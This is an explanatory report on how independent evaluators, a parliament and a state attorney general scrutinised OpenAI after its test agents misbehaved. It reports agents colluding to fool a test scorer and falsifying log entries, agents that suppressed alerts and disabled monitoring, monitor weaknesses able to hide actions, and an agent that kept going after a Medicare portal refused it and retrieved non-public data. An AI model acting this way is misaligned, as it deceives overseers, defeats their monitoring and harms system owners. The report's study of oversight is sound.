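The roughly 1,200 agents on the board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack grew out of their joint efforts to fool the program that scored the tests. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers.

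In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the team found were small trials. OpenAI's statement that no agent altered the logs its monitors read may still be true, since these agents seem to have falsified entries as they were written rather than editing them afterwards, but the entries were wrong either way.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the agents lying but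 were not confident that they would have.

The investigators therefore had the same difficulty as the monitors they might one day check, because they too relied on one model to read another's work and on people to check samples. A model from another developer would have been a natural choice to check the transcripts as well, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to read them.

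### What the investigation left out

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. According to The Decoder, the main items were running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR's team received the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

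The scope consisted of seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models they ran on, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they collaborated or hid what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had encouraged the misconduct.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it included the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but none of the questions covered why staff had carried on. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier message boards in training. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. Their work is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the published account of who knew and who decided to continue still rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

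Singh concludes that independent evaluators need time to verify evidence and a remit that includes the company's decisions. The broader remit would have changed more here, because the evaluators could not have explained the advice of 27 June even after a year with the transcripts.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report marks. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. It also removed some detail about how the research model was trained and used, and the report marks where. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

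In a footnote, the investigators admit to a subtler influence. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They were honest to disclose this, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone for this to happen, because the company decides whether to invite the investigators again.

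### An attack on the monitors

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring directly between 21 July and 11 August, Reuters reported in October in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and required them to keep their company-issued devices there. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

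This exercise came closer to checking the monitors themselves than the transcript work did. The researchers looked for cases that OpenAI had not thought of, while the company's own replay of the July breach showed how its new monitors handled a known case.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier reviews, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so the results are a poor guide to the layers OpenAI described in October.

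### The argument over who controls the findings

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access," and the company said they should have "editorial independence."

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The laboratories feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the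 full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But assessors often need the same facts that laboratories keep secret. Information about how a company trained a model is valuable to competitors, but the training is also the most likely reason the model cheats.

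Banning assessors from working at two laboratories would also have drawbacks. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations have comparable experience. Someone who has studied one company's monitors can more easily recognise the same weakness in another's, as the series of faults in Irregular's tests suggests.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. They focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. That focus is sensible because the July breach came out of internal testing. The table draws on OpenAI's terms as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced them.

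| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | No term reported | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records |
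| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in the later stage of training | Six weeks, with a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training runs | No term reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

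Within its one run, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a wider test of the monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

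### Rules for talking and publishing

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Withholding deserves more attention than redaction, because an assessor can only guess at the effect of information it has never seen.

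Apollo cannot publish something solely because an OpenAI employee said it. Either OpenAI must formally attest to it or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could publish that if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to formally confirm it.

OpenAI may decline, and Apollo may then say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A dispute can therefore end with a public notice that the two sides disagree, from which readers learn that something is missing but not whether it matters. The rule protects against publishing gossip, and a company should be able to correct a mistaken employee. But it works less well when the company would prefer the employee's account to be wrong. An outside person who could see the evidence and decide would settle such cases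 better, if both sides trusted them.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection, and will list the questions it could not assess. Transluce, according to Mowshowitz, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit for a programme about internal use.

The companies also need rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI said in September that laboratories and assessors should disclose them. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though it accepts free credits. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that has been a takeover target might have reason to stay on good terms with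 the potential buyer.

Under the stricter standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. None of these rules removes the conflict Wijk and colleagues described in their footnote, because the laboratory still chooses its assessors.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Any of the four could prove false, but an assessor could disprove some much more easily than others.

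Apollo would refute the claim "Training did not incentivize subversion" if it found training exercises in which agents that got around a control earned more reward than agents that respected it. Evidence that the model then got around controls more often would make the case against the claim much stronger. The training data and the records of interventions are the right places to look. But even if the claim is true, the model could still misbehave, as the agent in the September run did.

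One clear, repeatable example would refute the claim that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim. If a tester finds no subversion in 1,000 test runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 cases a day across 100,000 daily sessions. The result also depends on how strong the tests were, so it matters that Apollo will have the tools and computing power to run its own tests.

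The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is the boldest, since a single incident in the logs would disprove it. Its truth may also depend on how subversion is defined. In July OpenAI paused a model that had misbehaved during limited internal use, and someone would have to decide whether that misbehaviour was covert enough to count. Apollo will see behaviour that the monitors flagged, but to test this claim it also needs a sample of unflagged sessions. Otherwise it will miss whatever the monitors missed.

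It would count against "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" if a model subverted a control while its written reasoning looked innocent, or if it wrote down its plan and the monitors missed it. Apollo could look for both by giving a model a hidden goal and checking whether the monitors notice. A model told to hide something may hide it differently from one that learned to in training, so it would be weaker evidence if the monitors passed this test than if they failed it.

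Much of the evidence for the claims about tests and internal use depends on this last claim. If a model can subvert controls without leaving readable signs, a clean record in testing and daily use could mean either that no subversion happened or that nobody could detect it. Apollo would do well to first settle whether such subversion can be detected, although the stages announced so far begin with training.

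### Whether the access is like an employee's

Mowshowitz calls the four assessors credible, is glad that the programme exists, and notes that OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but he says it plainly does not meet Altman's pledge. The assessments are short, and the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

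NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it cites come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

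The rule about contacts may discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. He does not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to make others more cautious. All three said the new terms retreated from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

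OpenAI has responded that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. OpenAI also says the access rules have to balance depth against security and confidentiality.

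Wijk and colleagues had more material than they could read, which is a good argument for a narrow scope. Six people who spend four months on four claims may learn more than six people with access to the whole laboratory. But this is a reason for assessors to choose a narrow question, and it does not justify limiting whom they may ask about it.

The warnings OpenAI had before the breach are a fair test of the pilot. Evidence of what people did with them would be in messages, incident notes and the memories of people OpenAI might not have put on a list. An assessor studying a training run's transcripts would probably learn about the board but not the warnings. The four assessments mostly address one of the seven questions, what watches the agents, and would reveal little about who approved a test, who could stop it or who let it restart.

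### Anthropic's employee-like access

Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

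Including company practices is important because it lets METR write about decisions as well as models. The day before, METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which the OpenAI pilot restricts.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow piece of work and needs approval to publish. In the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it may challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

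METR's 5 November report shows how redactions can limit what readers can check, even when assessors have good access. METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, according to Rodriguez in the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Its best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

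Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledged.

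Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said that its models had not reached that point. METR's estimate for October puts the overall pace at about that level, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though with a wide margin of error. An outsider could therefore cast doubt on Anthropic's judgment, but the company still decides whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

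He also said that this project began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it. The embedded team's access had begun by 23 November, but METR's list of publications that day included nothing presented as the team's work. It did include two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November.

### Who can require a check

OpenAI and Anthropic both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that abandoned its assessors would face embarrassment but no legal penalty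 under it.

The accord also leaves the companies to decide what counts as a check. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for conducting the assessments. OpenAI's assessments, for example, include training and internal use because the company chose to include them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation.

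A law could take that choice away from the companies. Singh reports that OpenAI has backed the mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Such a requirement would ease the pressure that METR's investigators described, since a company could not respond to a harsh report by ending audits. But if the company still chose its auditor, it could hire a more lenient one the next year.

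California has taken up the question of who may audit, with a registry of auditors. The registry could help buyers and regulators distinguish qualified auditors from those who are merely friendly to the laboratory. A registry alone does not give auditors access to a laboratory, so it is most useful when laboratories are also required to undergo audits.

Whether such laws apply to internal use depends on how they define the models and activities they cover. A duty that began with a product's release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. An annual audit would also rarely coincide with an incident. The breach and the misconduct that led to it lasted from 12 May to 13 July, so a short audit on a random date that year would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within that period. An audit would mainly be useful for reviewing the records afterwards,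 including the decisions to carry on. Auditors could do this only if the company had to keep those records and hand them over.

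## Answering to governments after an unauthorised access

OpenAI's outside assessors work on terms the company has accepted, but governments can ask questions it has not agreed to. By November 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee had questioned OpenAI about an agent that got into a government health portal, and California had sued the company over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

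### An agent looking for health statistics

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also ran a website where researchers could look up aggregate Medicare statistics. In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicine.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way round the restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data. The breach occurred early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, so accounts give both dates.

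OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected that the agent had carried on after the portal refused it.

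The failure was in checking how the agent behaved on the websites it visited. No sandbox failed, because OpenAI meant the agent to use the internet. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. If a monitor was checking this run in June, it either missed the intrusion or raised an alert that led to nothing.

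Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the breach either, although the portal's restrictions had blocked the agent at first. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After OpenAI told the agency about the breach, staff searched their logs, which they had seen no reason to do before, to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described.

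### Twelve weeks until the owner heard

The portal's operators had not noticed the access, so they depended on OpenAI to tell them about it. The tabled documents show how the news passed from one party to the next.

| Step | Time taken | Who could have moved faster |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | About eight weeks | OpenAI |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | Four weeks | OpenAI |
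| From the email to someone reading it | A day and a half | OpenAI, by choosing another channel, or Services Australia |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline on 15 September | Four days | Services Australia |
| From the shutdown to telling the prime minister's office on 19 September | Four days | Services Australia and its minister |
| From then to the public announcement on 24 September | Five days | The government |

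OpenAI's security team sent the email, so in practice that team had the duty to tell the owner. Who decided when to send it is not public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts." That is a fair reason to wait some days, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But OpenAI took four weeks, and Services Australia staff still had to validate the report themselves, which took two working days. The portal stayed online throughout, with a weakness that someone else could have found.

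OpenAI also sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. When the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, wanted more detail, it contacted OpenAI's team in Australia. That team could presumably have phoned the agency in August.

The email described a "security vulnerability," and Services Australia treated it as one. Staff confirmed the weakness, graded the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The impact scale measured damage, but this incident mattered mainly because an AI agent had caused it. On 19 September, someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. It had not, because its security staff had concentrated on verifying and fixing the fault, much as OpenAI's responders had on 5 July. A rule that every intrusion by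 an AI agent be referred to the institute, whatever its impact, would have avoided the delay on the Australian side.

Services Australia has itself been slow to report breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over several years. It reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. The auditor also found that the agency had no legal power to make other organisations tell it about breaches involving its credentials, and recommended that the government consider ways to get it timely notice. But the recommendation concerns breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers, so it would not have required OpenAI to report unauthorised access by an agent that saw no such identifiers.

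### Deadlines counted in business days

In September OpenAI set voluntary targets for making such incidents public. A member of the minister's staff summarised them from press reports on 18 September. The company would report incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

The Medicare breach came before the targets, so OpenAI did not miss them, but they are useful for comparison. Counting from 12 August, the first limit would have expired on 20 August and the second on 28 August. OpenAI sent its email on 9 September, San Francisco time, which was the 19th business day. Albanese told the public on the 29th.

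If a company starts counting on the day it considers an incident ready for disclosure, it can investigate for a month and still meet a six-day target. The four weeks OpenAI spent validating the facts might then not count. A deadline binds the company only if it starts from an event the company cannot postpone, such as the first internal record of the breach.

OpenAI had said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires companies to report a serious cyber-security breach within five days of becoming aware of it. It might not have helped here. The Australians graded the breach as low in impact, so it may not count as serious, and reports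 under the code go to European authorities, not to the owner of the affected system.

Developers need separate deadlines for telling the system's owner and telling the public. The owner should hear first, even if the facts are incomplete, because it can close the gap while the developer is still investigating. A public report can wait until the gap is closed. But the owner may have other reasons for wanting silence. Three days after the portal went offline, Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. With the portal offline, the strongest security reason for keeping quiet had gone, though staff were still checking the logs.

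### The parliamentary hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in Sydney before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October, after the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and said OpenAI's response was "not good enough." He promised that the company would in future notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and that it would review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

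His most useful answer was less prominent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The committee therefore knew about the breach only because OpenAI had looked for it and reported it. OpenAI deserved criticism, but if companies that disclose breaches receive only criticism, others might decide not to look for them. A legal duty to report would not require companies to look, so it should come with a duty to monitor. The government was considering mandatory reporting, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it.

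OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search old runs, with its models reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated processors. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search also changed what was known about the access in Australia. In September Marles had said that the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared entirely normal, but by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

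Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sound advice, since the Medicare portal was an old system and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. But following it would also mean that website owners pay for defences against agents like OpenAI's.

By late November the inquiry had produced more documents but no final account. The minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled the emails on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The government set up a taskforce to examine how agencies respond to incidents involving AI and whether anyone had broken the law. The legal question is difficult because computer-crime laws mostly assume a person who intends to gain access. OpenAI intended the agent to find statistics, and the agent chose how to do it. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI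 safety law in 2027.

### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The main source for the state's case is his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Its claims are allegations that no court has ruled on.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, which made the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable." It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that its tests were under control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

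California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Depending on how OpenAI counted, losing control could mean anything from one forbidden request to the takeover of a server. The state also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. If it means the Medicare portal, that is an overstatement, since the portal held aggregate statistics.

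The claim about culture will be harder to prove than the incidents, because it depends on what managers knew when they made their choices. The New York Times described emails in which two employees warned executives about thin monitoring, and these would be relevant evidence. The state also uses OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may notice that he would have had less to cite if OpenAI had published less.

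The suit relies on two legal duties. The first is to comply with California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is to avoid creating a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

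OpenAI could reply that the tests have great social value because they show how dangerous a model is before anyone releases it. The dispute would then depend on whether OpenAI could have run the same tests more safely. OpenAI now monitors such tests, which suggests that it could have. But California courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier fault, so the state will need evidence of what OpenAI knew in June and July.

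The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI return money and give up profits gained through the alleged practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The most important of these is the order to make changes, which Engadget expects to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments (*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by two companies, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than OpenAI says it spends on one day of its review. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer reached by a misleading statement.

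### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major laboratories had found. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Other laboratories have had similar breaches, as the tests with Irregular showed. This gives OpenAI only a limited defence, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The similar breaches are more useful as an argument about fairness, or for rules that cover the whole industry. The federal investigation that followed the breach covers several companies.

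The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling. The company says it has briefed state officials several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could choose what to explain in its briefings without handing over the underlying records that the state subpoenaed.

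### What a committee or a court can find out

Those records could come out in the lawsuit. Before a trial, in a process called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Myrow quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, who thinks this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened." The state's lawyers could ask who gave the advice on 27 June, to whom, and whether anyone senior heard it. Apollo, by contrast, cannot publish what an engineer tells it without other evidence.

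Discovery could also help resolve contradictions in the public record. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's first public account credited its own security team. Dated messages would show who knew what on 19 and 20 July.

An Australian committee has less power over a company based in California. Kwon gave it an apology, an explanation and a useful concession, but the emails that the government tabled came from the government's side. They show to the minute when Services Australia opened OpenAI's message, but not what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other between 12 August and 10 September. Such committees also rarely put witnesses on oath, although misleading a committee can be a contempt of parliament.

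Neither route can replace OpenAI's own review. Lawyers and politicians could not have searched billions of runs, and without that search nobody would have known to ask about Medicare. They are better placed to ask why people made their decisions, which a company's review may leave out. They also act late, with the committee meeting 15 weeks after the Medicare breach and California suing four months after the one at Hugging Face. A court order could make later tests safer, but the case may take years or settle before any evidence becomes public. Staff who expect lawyers to read their messages may also write fewer of them, leaving the next investigator with less evidence.

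Both governments have placed the blame on the company, and neither has named a person at fault. In Sydney, Kwon apologised on behalf of OpenAI without identifying who had decided to wait. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying he rejects passing the blame to machines and the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility. But the two named defendants are both organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the other hundred are "Does," placeholders for parties the state may identify later.

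Suing the company makes sense, because only the company can change how it runs its tests. But a penalty would come out of its general funds, and the manager who accepted the risk might never have to explain that decision. For now, the public can find out which Australian officials handled the warning, but not who at OpenAI held it back for four weeks.
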